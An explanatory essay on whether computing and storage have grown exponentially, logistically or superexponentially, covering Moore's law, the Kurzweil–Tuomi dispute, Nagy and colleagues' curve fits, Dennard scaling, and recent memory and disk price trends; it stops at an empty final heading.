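# Exponential or S-shaped: how information technology grows, and the feedback models that explain it

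## The growth curves and the quantities they describe

Information technology has improved for decades at a roughly steady percentage per year. Chips hold more components, a dollar buys more calculation and storage, communication lines carry more data, and in the last few years AI systems have managed longer and harder tasks. Most forecasters describe this growth as exponential. Some think it is faster than exponential, and others think it is the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The three curves can be nearly identical over past years and still give forecasts that differ by factors of thousands.

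American oil production is an example from outside computing. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), a physicist's case against runaway technological growth, fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to cumulative crude oil production in the United States. The exponential fitted about as well as the S-curve from 1859 to 1951, but it diverged from the data after that. An analyst in 1951, with more than ninety years of good records, could not have told from the quality of the fit which curve production was following.

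### Exponential, logistic and faster than exponential

Let N be the quantity that grows and t the time in years. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per year. Its differential equation is dN/dt = rN, where r is the continuous growth rate, so N grows at a rate proportional to its current size. The solution is N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting level. Setting e^(rt) equal to 2 gives the doubling time, ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. At a continuous rate of 35% a year, a quantity doubles in about two years and is multiplied by e^14, about 1.2 million, in forty years.

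A continuous growth rate of 35% compounds within the year, so it produces a rise of 42% from one January to the next. A rise of 35% from January to January would multiply the quantity by only about 163,000 over the same forty years.

On a linear scale, an exponential curve looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply, although any short stretch of it looks straight. On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential curve is a straight line on this scale, and its slope gives the growth rate.

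People also use "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast", which has caused confusion. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser, recounts a dispute between the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, who had criticised claims of exponential trends in computing. Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, then the multimillion-dollar computer he used in 1967 and the vastly faster one he had recently bought for $2,000 never existed. But Tuomi had not denied the improvement or called it linear, and two data points, however far apart, cannot show whether the growth between them was exponential. Here, "exponential" therefore means growth by a constant percentage per year.

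The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M), where M is the ceiling. Modis describes its rate of growth as proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. The solution is N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, t₀, when N is half the ceiling. Long before t₀, N/M is close to zero, so the equation is approximately the exponential one, dN/dt = rN. The percentage growth rate, r(1 − N/M), falls from the start, but at first too little to notice. The curve is S-shaped on a linear chart, while on a logarithmic chart it starts as a nearly straight line and then flattens.

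Superexponential growth is any growth whose doubling time shrinks, and on a logarithmic chart it curves upwards. In double exponential growth, the growth rate grows exponentially at rate g. The equation is dN/dt = r₀e^(gt)N, and its solution is N(t) = N₀ exp[(r₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]. On a logarithmic scale, its curve looks like an ordinary exponential on a linear scale. N becomes enormous but remains finite at any date.

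Hyperbolic growth follows the equation dN/dt = cN^a with a greater than 1 (at exactly 1, growth is exponential). With a = 2, the solution is N(t) = 1/(c(T − t)), which goes to infinity at the date T. N doubles each time the time left before T halves. If T is twenty years away, the first doubling takes ten years, the next five and the next two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into the twenty years. For other values of a above 1, successive doubling times shrink by a different fraction, but their sum is still finite. On both linear and logarithmic vertical scales, the curve approaches vertical as it nears T.

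The table follows four quantities that all start at 1 and all grow at first by a continuous 35% a year.

| Curve | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 10,000 | 33 | 988 | 9,918 |
| Exponential | 33 | 1,097 | 1.2 million |
| Double exponential, growth rate rising 2% a year | 48 | 5,470 | 2.1 billion |
| Hyperbolic, a = 1.1 | 74 | 169,000 | no value: infinite in year 29 |

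After ten years the logistic and the exponential agree to the nearest whole number. After twenty they are 10% apart, a difference that noise in the data could easily hide, and after forty the exponential is more than a hundred times larger. In the hyperbolic row, an exponent only slightly above 1 makes the quantity infinite within thirty years.

The best-known hyperbolic fit concerns human population. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that if population went on growing as it had for two millennia, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* gives their equation as dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k), with a best-fitting k of about 1, and notes that the real population in 1994 was above the formula's prediction. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that growth began to fall behind the formula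 at about that time, partly because birth rates declined. The predicted date is now a few weeks away. According to Time, von Foerster did not really expect the population to become infinite. No real quantity can reach infinity, so a hyperbolic law has to break down before its date T, but the population case shows that it can describe the data very well until quite late.

### The "knee" of an exponential

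Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, wrote that information technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. He marked the knee on a linear chart. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) answered that exponential curves have no knees, which is mathematically correct.

The bend, or knee, that people see in an exponential curve on a linear chart depends on where the chart ends. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 in year 10. On a chart of those ten years, the curve seems to bend around year 7, when it reaches an eighth of the chart's height. If the chart covers twenty years instead, the vertical axis has to run up to about a million. The value for year 7 is then about one eight-thousandth of the height, too small to see, and the bend appears around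 year 17. Because e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) × e^(rt), moving along an exponential by s years has the same effect as multiplying the whole curve by a constant. Every stretch of a given length therefore has the same shape, and the bend always appears about three doublings from the right-hand edge. Someone who plots the data up to the present will always find that the knee seems to have only just arrived.

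Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, makes a reasonable point about observers. He recalls that the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s and hardly anyone outside the field noticed, but when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later, everyone did. The growth factor was four both times, but the later growth affected far more people. Modis, who also denies that exponentials have knees, accepts the word "knee" for the moment when a process begins to affect society seriously, but warns that this definition is subjective and has large uncertainties.

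Kurzweil also tells a parable about lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1% of a lake when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The story has a special moment only because the size of the lake puts a ceiling on the growth. A pure exponential has no such moment, while a logistic curve has one when it reaches half its ceiling and a hyperbola has one at its date T.

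### What is growing

A growth rate means little until one knows which quantity it describes, and accounts of technological progress slide easily from one quantity to another.

Components per chip is the number of transistors and other parts on one piece of silicon, not a direct measure of speed. Rieber notes that in 2004 the clock speed of processors, the rate at which a chip steps through its operations, stopped improving exponentially while the number of transistors per chip kept rising. Different features of a single device can also improve at different rates. Hard disks gained capacity much faster than speed, because a disk has to turn and an arm has to move across it. The Computer History Museum's *2015* page on fifty years of Moore's law describes this lag.

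Price-performance is the amount of computation, storage or bandwidth that a fixed sum buys, adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil prefers it to transistor counts because it captures improvements in computer design as well as chip manufacturing. It is also what buyers care about. It leaves more room for judgement, though, because someone has to decide what counts as a unit of computation. Kurzweil's own projection switches units in 2000, from conventional calculations to the simpler kind that neural networks use, which he estimates cost no more than a hundredth as much. He estimates that this change alone is worth about six years of progress.

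Some figures describe record machines and chips rather than typical ones. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) charts the largest supercomputer of each year, which rises when chips improve and also when a government spends more. In 2024 a company unveiled a chip with 4 trillion transistors, according to Live Science's *Science history*. Such a chip shows what a company was able and willing to build, which may be far from what an ordinary buyer gets at an ordinary price.

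The total amount of computing installed in the world depends even more directly on spending. If price-performance doubles every two years and annual spending on computers doubles every four, the computing that people buy each year doubles every sixteen months. Treating this growth as improvement in the technology alone would overstate the rate of improvement by half.

The number of users cannot exceed the population, so growth in adoption must eventually become an S-curve. The level at which adoption will stop is still hard to predict. Modis held that Internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and that outside America and the European Union it would level off at 33% within ten years, though he granted that numbers in Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor. Test scores also have a known ceiling, since no system can score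 above 100%. The definition of performance sets no such ceiling. Physics may well limit how many calculations a dollar can buy, but researchers have to find that limit.

### Moore's claims and Kurzweil's

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that at any given time, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Adding components spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past a certain point manufacturing defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the cheapest number at 50 in 1965. That number had roughly doubled every year, based on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page. Moore saw no reason the pace would not continue for at least ten years,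 which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, counted the components on the most complex chips available. He split the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors: about 20 from larger chips, about 32 from finer lines and about 100 from cleverer design, which wasted less of the surface. He expected the first two to continue, but thought design could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

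The two-year version became the standard, and Intel's *Press Kit* still adds the economic condition of a "minimal rise in cost". A third version, circulated in the press, has chip performance doubling every eighteen months. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed, and that these revisions made it look like one accurate prediction. Over forty years, doubling every year gives a factor of about a trillion, doubling every eighteen months about 100 million, and doubling every two years about a million.

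Kurzweil claims far more than Moore did. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace", a passage that Rieber quotes. In 2001, he argued that computing speed per dollar had grown faster than exponentially across the twentieth century, doubling every three years at first and every year by the end. He argued that integrated circuits, which Moore's law describes, were only the latest of five technologies to carry the trend. He accepts that each technology follows its own S-curve, but holds that a new technology takes over as growth in the old one slows. He has also included the rate of adoption among the aspects that grow exponentially, but adoption has to stop when everyone has adopted.

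## Whether the long historical records are exponential

Testing Kurzweil's claim that computing sped up across the twentieth century requires records that begin long before the first chip. Koh and Magee published such records in 2006, in *A Functional Approach for Studying Technological Progress*. They compared devices by function rather than construction, so punch cards and optical disks, which both store information, can appear on the same chart. They measured storage, bandwidth and computation, each with and without adjusting for cost. They then fitted an exponential to each series and estimated a constant annual rate of progress.

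In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested whether the growth rate was constant and found that it had risen over time in all six series.

### Six series and a shape parameter

Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Storage runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks, bandwidth from single cables through coaxial to optical ones, and computation from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Storage is measured in information per unit of volume, bandwidth in kilobits per second, and computation in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The cost versions use 2004 dollars.

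Like Koh and Magee, Nagy and colleagues included a device in a series only if nothing earlier outperformed it. This is practical with patchy historical data, because one can know which machine was best in 1920 without knowing about every machine on sale. It also means that a series can never fall, and that it shows the best performance available rather than the performance of what most people used.

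Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithm of performance. That method assumes a straight trend, and it assumes that one year's deviation from the trend is independent of the next year's. When Nagy and colleagues examined the deviations, neither assumption held, so they replaced the straight line with a more flexible formula:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β correspond to the intercept and slope of the old straight line. The shape parameter λ (lambda) sets the type of growth. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(α + βt). Differentiating the formula gives dy/dt = βy^(1 − λ), which is the equation dN/dt = cN^a from the previous section with a = 1 − λ. A positive λ therefore means growth slower than exponential, and a negative λ means hyperbolic growth.

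Under this formula, the doubling time implied by the growth rate at any moment is (ln 2/β)[1 + λ(α + βt)], which changes linearly over time with slope λ ln 2. In a hypothetical case where λ is −0.1 and the doubling time in 1900 is eight years, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.07 years per year. It falls to about one year by 2000 and reaches zero around 2015, when performance becomes infinite.

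Nagy and colleagues also allow deviations from the trend to be correlated, with the correlation fading exponentially as the time between them grows. If progress is ahead of the trend one year, it will probably be ahead the next year too, so anyone who treats the two years as independent evidence will be overconfident about the shape of the curve.

Even with this allowance, λ was below zero for all six measures, and the approximate 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The plain exponential therefore failed in every case, and doubling times had shrunk. Each fitted curve also implies a date at which performance becomes infinite, but the margins of error were so wide that Nagy and colleagues considered the dates useless for forecasting.

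The six rejections are closer to three pieces of evidence than to six, because the measures come in pairs that follow the same kinds of device. The test also covers each record as a whole, so a long period of slow exponential growth followed by a period of fast exponential growth would also produce a negative λ, even if the growth rate had not risen for decades. The results therefore rule out one constant rate since the days of punch cards and mechanical calculators, but they don't show whether the rate was still rising when the data ended.

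### Four curves through the same points

Nagy and colleagues compared four curves to see how much they could learn from the data about the form of the acceleration. The parameter counts in the table include two parameters that describe the correlated deviations.

| Curve | Parameters | Percentage growth | What happens if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Constant | The same rate for ever |
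| Two-piece exponential | 6 | One constant rate up to a break, another after it | The later rate for ever |
| Double exponential | 5 | Rises exponentially | Ever faster, but finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | 5 | Rises without limit | Infinite at a definite date |

Extra parameters let a curve fit the data more closely, so a comparison has to correct for them. Nagy and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly the curve fits. Lower scores are better. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, all except raw bandwidth, while the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. But the differences were too small to rank these three curves, and only the plain exponential could clearly be ruled out.

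There are reasons to doubt the two-piece exponential's narrow lead. The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned Nagy and colleagues that anyone who chooses the segments by eye can tell whatever story they like, so they let the fitting procedure choose the date of the break. They also ran a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the improvement in fit justified the extra parameters, and it favoured two pieces over one for all six measures. Such a test can overstate the evidence for a break, because a search through every possible date will usually find a bend somewhere. Nagy and colleagues' more basic objection was that nothing in the model explains why a trend that changed once should not change again, so they expected the two-piece curve to forecast poorly.

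The three surviving curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards. Nagy and colleagues concede that all their fits describe the past and may not predict anything. They add that physical limits might end hyperbolic growth, or that cost might end it sooner, citing Jurvetson's estimate that the price of a chip factory was doubling every three years.

Their appendix offers a possible explanation of the hyperbola that involves no feedback from better technology to faster progress. In this explanation, an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives when the last is ready. If the advances are fairly independent, the arrival date will usually follow one of the standard probability distributions for extreme values. If the cost of the technology at any date depends only on the probability that the innovation has arrived by then, and the costs of independent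 technologies add up, cost must be proportional to minus the logarithm of that probability. Performance, the inverse of cost, then follows the formula with λ.

A negative λ corresponds to a distribution with a last possible date. By that date the innovation is certain to have arrived, its cost has fallen to zero and its performance has become infinite. This does not explain why λ should be negative. The hyperbola follows only if there is a last possible date, and the only reason to believe there is one is that a hyperbola fitted the data.

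The study does not test the S-curve, because none of its four curves has a ceiling. A single logistic curve would have fit the data poorly, since its percentage growth rate falls from the start and the measured growth rates rose. But growth could accelerate for a century and then level off, as it does in the equation dy/dt = cy^a(1 − y/M), where a is above 1 and M is the ceiling. While y is far below M, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is practically the same as the hyperbola. Nagy and colleagues could therefore have found the same results even if every measure was heading for a ceiling.

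### A wartime break or a smooth acceleration

The Yale economist Nordhaus looked at computation alone in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. He measured what computers could do rather than how many parts they contained. By that measure, performance had improved since manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison. The top of that range is about 45 times the bottom, a difference of five or six doublings, so the total improvement is uncertain by several years' worth of progress.

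An earlier draft, Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002), shows the size of the break more clearly. It puts the gain since 1900 at a factor of 1 to 5 trillion, an average of 30 to 35% a year, but growth was much slower than that before the Second World War and faster after it. In the whole century before the war, performance had improved by perhaps a factor of ten, doubling about every thirty years. Performance must then have improved at least a hundred-billion-fold in the sixty years or so after 1940, which requires growth of more than 50% a year, or a doubling at least every twenty months.

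The computer scientist Jim Gray saw two changes of pace instead of one. In his Turing Award lecture, published as *What Next?* (1999), he charted performance relative to price, using data from Hans Moravec, Larry Roberts and Gordon Bell. He measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. This is better than counting instructions alone, because an instruction that handles 64 bits does more than one that handles 8. He found that the ratio of performance to price doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years with discrete electronics between 1955 and 1985, and every year with large-scale integrated circuits from 1985.

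Gray and Nordhaus disagree about the early decades. Gray's doubling every seven years multiplies performance by about 140 between 1890 and 1940, whereas the Nordhaus draft gives only a factor of ten for the whole century before the war. They probably differ because Gray's first period runs to 1960. A single line through those seventy years averages the slow growth of a half-century of mechanical calculators with the faster growth of the first fifteen years of electronic computers, which hides the break that Nordhaus found.

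For computation, a break in the 1940s seems to fit the record better than a smooth curve. If the doubling time did fall from about thirty years to under two, a smooth curve would show much of that acceleration before the war, but Nordhaus found little improvement of any kind in those years. A break also has an obvious cause, since electronic parts replaced mechanical ones. However, this evidence comes from a small number of old machines, and from comparisons between mechanical calculators and computers that did quite different work. The case for a break is weaker for storage and bandwidth. Nagy and colleagues explicitly declined to treat their fitted breaks as technological revolutions.

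Gray's figures suggest that growth accelerated further after the war, though some of the acceleration may come from his accounting. Elsewhere in the lecture, he attributes the yearly doubling since 1985 to hardware that improved by 60% a year and software that improved by 40%. The hardware improvement alone would produce a doubling in about eighteen months. That is still faster than the earlier doubling time of 2.3 years, but the acceleration is much smaller than his chart shows.

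Whether the record is read as a series of breaks or as a smooth curve makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose that someone in 1999 had extended Gray's trend by ten years. If performance for a given price kept doubling every year, it would rise about a thousandfold by 2009. But the doubling time had shrunk from 2.3 years to one between the middle of the second period and the middle of the third. If it kept shrinking by the same percentage each year, which is double exponential growth, the ten-year gain would be about 60,000-fold. If it kept shrinking by the same number of weeks each year, which is hyperbolic growth, the doubling time would reach zero around 2009 and performance would become infinite. That did not happen, but the figures available in 1999 did not rule it out. Gray noted only that some people expected the acceleration to continue and others thought it might soon stop.

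### Tuomi's case against the exponential

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never been valid. He checked the popular versions of the law, which concern transistors, processing power and the price of computing, against the data.

By Intel's own figures, its first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and its Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million. Doubling every eighteen months would have produced about 1.5 billion transistors by 2000, while doubling every two years would have produced about 52 million. The actual doubling time over the 29 years averaged about two years.

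Tuomi objects that the growth was far from regular along the way. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, about every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and only about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count then jumped, largely because Intel began to put memory on the same chip as the processor. One version of its Celeron chip had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998. A second version, a couple of months later, had 19 million, and the extra transistors were memory. On a graph of transistor counts, this looks like rapid progress in processors, although the memory had previously been on separate chips.

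He also points out that the result depends heavily on the date assigned to each chip. Memory chips that held 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but one might date them to 1983 based on the number shipped, which presumably reflects the lowest production cost. There is a good case for the later date, because Moore's original claim concerned the cheapest number of components at a given time. People who publish graphs rarely explain which date they use, and a choice of dates seven years apart makes it easy to get points to fall on a line. Always using the date of first appearance for record-setting devices removes some of this freedom, but the charts then include chips that few people could yet afford.

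Tuomi's most interesting evidence concerns prices, but he miscalculates how long they took to halve. He cites estimates by Berndt and colleagues of how quickly quality-adjusted desktop computer prices fell, and a lower estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes for the late 1990s. He converts each annual fall into a halving time and concludes that prices never halved in eighteen months. But in these conversions he treats a fall of 41% a year as though it were growth of 41% a year. A price that falls by 41% a year is at 59% of its original level after one year and 35% after two, so it halves in about sixteen months.

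| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time in Tuomi | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The correction changes part of his argument. On the figures from Berndt and colleagues, the popular eighteen-month rule was wrong for most of the period but only slightly too slow for the late 1990s. The correction strengthens his more general claim that the rate was not constant, because the halving time fell by more than half in two decades. The estimates also depend heavily on method. Of the two for the late 1990s, which cover nearly the same years and the same kind of machine, one has prices halving almost three times as fast as the other.

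The usual way to adjust computer prices for quality is to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or processor speed, and then follow the price of a fixed bundle of features. Tuomi objects that this method misses entirely new capabilities. For example, an Internet connection makes a computer far more valuable to its owner, even if its speed and memory stay the same. Nordhaus avoids buyers' valuations by measuring performance directly, and he finds much larger price declines than those in the official statistics. But performance has no natural unit. Tuomi notes that computer makers learned to write software tuned to the standard speed tests, and that some tests ended up measuring this skill more than processor speed.

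Some measures sped up while others slowed down. Desktop computer prices fell at an increasing rate, but the decline in memory chip prices slowed. Tuomi cites an index by Grimm in which memory prices fell by about 41% a year in the late 1970s and by only about 19% a year between 1986 and 1996. Growth in transistor counts was also slowing until memory moved onto the processor. Whether the last quarter of the twentieth century shows acceleration or a slowdown therefore depends on the series chosen, and the century-long acceleration that Nagy and colleagues measured does not show up consistently over those twenty-five years.

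Still, Tuomi holds the exponential to a very strict standard. When he fits one to Intel's transistor counts, the largest discrepancy he describes is the Pentium II of 1997, which had some five million fewer transistors than the curve predicts. The shortfall is about 70% of the chip's actual count, but on a logarithmic scale it is less than one doubling, in a series that went through about fourteen. That is a small error for a forecast, and no real quantity follows a smooth curve exactly. The useful test is whether the deviations form a systematic bend after allowing for noise, which Nagy and colleagues later tried to determine using a model with correlated errors.

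### What Tuomi and Kurzweil disagreed about

*Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003), a notice on Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI, announced that Kurzweil and Tuomi would debate at the Accelerating Change conference. Kurzweil's argument from his 1967 computer showed only that the improvement was huge, which is compatible with an irregular growth rate. Tuomi had already accepted that the improvement was huge. He had written that technology had advanced rapidly "without doubt", and by his own figures transistor counts rose almost 19,000-fold in 29 years.

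Kurzweil did not believe in a constant growth rate either, since he held that the doubling time had shrunk. His view and Tuomi's both imply that the long record is not strictly exponential.

Kurzweil and Tuomi did differ about the future. Kurzweil thought the acceleration was regular enough to extend for decades. Tuomi thought the chip industry had grown quickly because new uses for its products kept appearing from outside the industry. These were calculators and memory chips, then the personal computer, then the Internet, and each arrived when the industry was running short of customers. He wrote that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter," and in 2002 he predicted that the industry's self-sustaining growth was about to end.

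The number of transistors per chip, Moore's original subject, kept rising long after 2002, so his forecast was premature in that respect. But he was right that an extrapolation depends heavily on the growth rate it assumes. The industry's 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every eighteen months, yet based its near-term processor forecasts on a doubling every three years. Over forty years, the first rate gives about 10,000 times as many transistors as the second.

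## Measures that slowed and measures that kept growing

In 2014, Rieber and Muehlhauser surveyed computing trends to test Kurzweil's claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. They found that clock speed had stalled, improvement in memory had slowed and disk prices had stopped falling, while transistors per chip and computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. Since then, computations per dollar have kept rising quickly for AI chips, but a gigabyte of memory or disk space costs more in 2026 than it did in 2024.

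### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

The clock in the 1981 IBM PC produced about 5 million pulses a second (5 MHz). Processors reached about 2 billion (2 GHz) in 2000, so clock speed had doubled every 2.2 years. It levelled off soon after at around 3.5 GHz. At the old rate, clock speeds would have risen another thousandfold between 2004 and 2026, but ordinary processors still run at a few gigahertz.

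The earlier growth depended on a scheme that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size, it takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fit on a chip. The engineers also cut the supply voltage to 0.7 of its former value. A transistor's switching power is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its former value, V² falls to about 0.5, and the smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast, so the power falls to 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half. Each transistor uses half the power in half the area, so the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre than before.

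Zhang (2022) writes in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* that each generation of processors had a clock about 40% faster, and the extra transistors let it do about 41% more work per pulse, so performance nearly doubled.

Dennard scaling failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold never switches off completely, and lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage current by ten or more. Once leakage used a substantial share of a chip's power, engineers had to keep the voltage roughly constant. At constant voltage, the same shrinking doubles the heat per square millimetre in each generation. Even if designers also hold the clock frequency constant,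 the heat rises by about 40%.

Designers therefore used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores can do twice as much work per second as one at the same clock speed, but only if the work divides into parts that can run at the same time. If a tenth of a program's work has to run one step after another, the program cannot run more than ten times faster than on one core, however many cores the chip has.

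Processors kept improving after 2004, but more slowly. Zhang puts the improvement in the twenty years before 2005 at a thousandfold, or 41% a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites figures showing that Intel's processors improved by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, while their prices fell by 42% a year. Cutting the price of a $300 processor by 42% every year would have reduced it to about $2 in nine years, so the 42% must refer to the price of a given level of quality. At these rates, performance doubled every 2.7 years and the price of a given quality halved every fifteen months.

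Kurzweil's 2005 book projected continued growth in clock speed to 2016, based on a 2002 industry roadmap. Rieber notes that actual clock speeds fell far short.

### Memory chips

The main working memory of a computer is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. For about twenty years, the capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years (59% a year). From 1998 it doubled only every two years (41% a year), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once (19% a year). Rieber takes these figures from a textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, who attribute the slowdown to manufacturing difficulties. The cost of SRAM, the faster memory that processors use for data they need immediately, fell steeply in the 1980s but less steeply after 1990.

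The fall in DRAM prices also slowed. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds that the price of a gigabyte fell tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, or 37% a year. But from 2010 to 2020 it fell only 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop would take about fourteen years.

Memory prices then rose by more than 400% from the start of 2024, largely because of demand from AI, according to a J.P. Morgan estimate that TechSpot reported in August 2026. At the rate prices have fallen since 2010, a fivefold drop takes about ten years, so the increase has undone roughly a decade of declines. It reflects a shortage rather than worse memory technology, and prices may well drop again once manufacturers build more factories, but any price-performance trend that ends in 2026 will include the shortage.

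### Disks after the Thai floods

The price of disk storage fell exponentially for about thirty years. Friese (2008), in a presentation to cost analysts, collected estimates of the annual fall published between 1999 and 2006, most of them between 30% and 45%. In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed some disk factories and prices rose. Prices were still comparatively flat in 2014, when Rieber and Muehlhauser attributed the slowdown, at least for the time being, to the floods.

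Disk prices never went back to falling by 40% a year. Backblaze, a storage company that buys disks in bulk, paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and just over 1.4 cents in November 2022, according to Blocks and Files' *Backblaze predicts HDD prices will fall to 1¢/GB by mid-2025*. That is an average fall of about 15% a year. At 40% a year, the price would have fallen to about 0.015 cents, almost a hundred times less. For 2017 to 2022, the article gives an annual fall of 9% and a total fall of 56%. These figures don't agree, since the total implies about 15% a year, but both rates are far below 40%.

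Disk prices had already begun to fall more slowly in 2010, and the slowdown lasted more than a decade, so the floods can't explain it. The more likely cause is that disks became harder to improve. To pack bits more tightly, manufacturers needed to heat each spot on the disk with a laser while writing to it, and drives that could do this were very hard to manufacture. Mergers had also left few companies to compete on price.

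Disk prices have since risen too. For example, a 24-terabyte Seagate disk cost between $249 and $299 for most of 2025 and $389 in January 2026, according to Club386's *HDD prices climb 46% in just four months*. The January price is 1.6 cents per gigabyte, more than Backblaze paid in 2022. Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026) reports that by September, 4- and 8-terabyte disks cost about twice as much as a year earlier, and attributes the increase to purchases by AI data centres.

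The capacity of the largest disks has kept growing in 2026, even though capacity per dollar has started to fall during the shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that Seagate has begun shipping laser-assisted disks of up to 44 terabytes to two cloud companies.

### Transistors per chip and the cost of a transistor

The number of transistors per chip has doubled about every two years for more than half a century, according to Our World in Data. Its article describes this as growth in transistor density, but its chart shows transistors per chip, which also rises when chips get larger. Moore had already counted larger chips separately from finer lines in 1975.

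Zhang argues that density is the better measure, and says it now takes more than three years to double. He proposes a formula in which the logarithm of density follows t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. This curve bends gradually on a logarithmic chart but never reaches a ceiling, so it is neither an exponential nor an S-curve. The formula gives much less slowing than he describes. If density doubled every two years in 1975, it would double about every 2.3 years in 2022 under his formula.

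Transistor density grew slowly between two recent chips from NVIDIA, the main designer of AI chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares the A100 with the H100, which followed about three years later, and finds that density rose by only 50% while the price per transistor increased. At that pace, density would take about five years to double, though two chips from one company are weak evidence for a trend.

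NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, reached much higher transistor counts partly by joining two pieces of silicon in one package. The company's chips had approached the largest area that lithography machines can print at once. Using two pieces doubles the number of transistors in a package even if the transistors are no better.

The cost of a transistor is the price of a finished silicon wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. Each new manufacturing process used to cut this cost by about 30%. The improvement stopped around 2012 with the 28-nanometre process, according to a 2014 analysis by Zvi Or-Bach. He has an interest in that conclusion because he runs a company developing a rival approach, which stacks circuits in layers, but 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google later reached the same one.

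Reported prices for TSMC's newest process, at 2 nanometres, differ. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) puts a wafer at 10 to 20% above the 3-nanometre price, while Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, relays a report of a 66% increase. At the lower estimate, transistors get cheaper if each wafer holds at least 20% more working ones. At the higher one, each wafer would need two-thirds more, a larger gain than NVIDIA got between the A100 and the H100.

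Moore's 1965 argument was about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. If the cost per transistor has not fallen since 2012, his economic reason for putting more transistors on each chip has largely gone, although the number per chip has kept rising.

### The price-performance of AI processors

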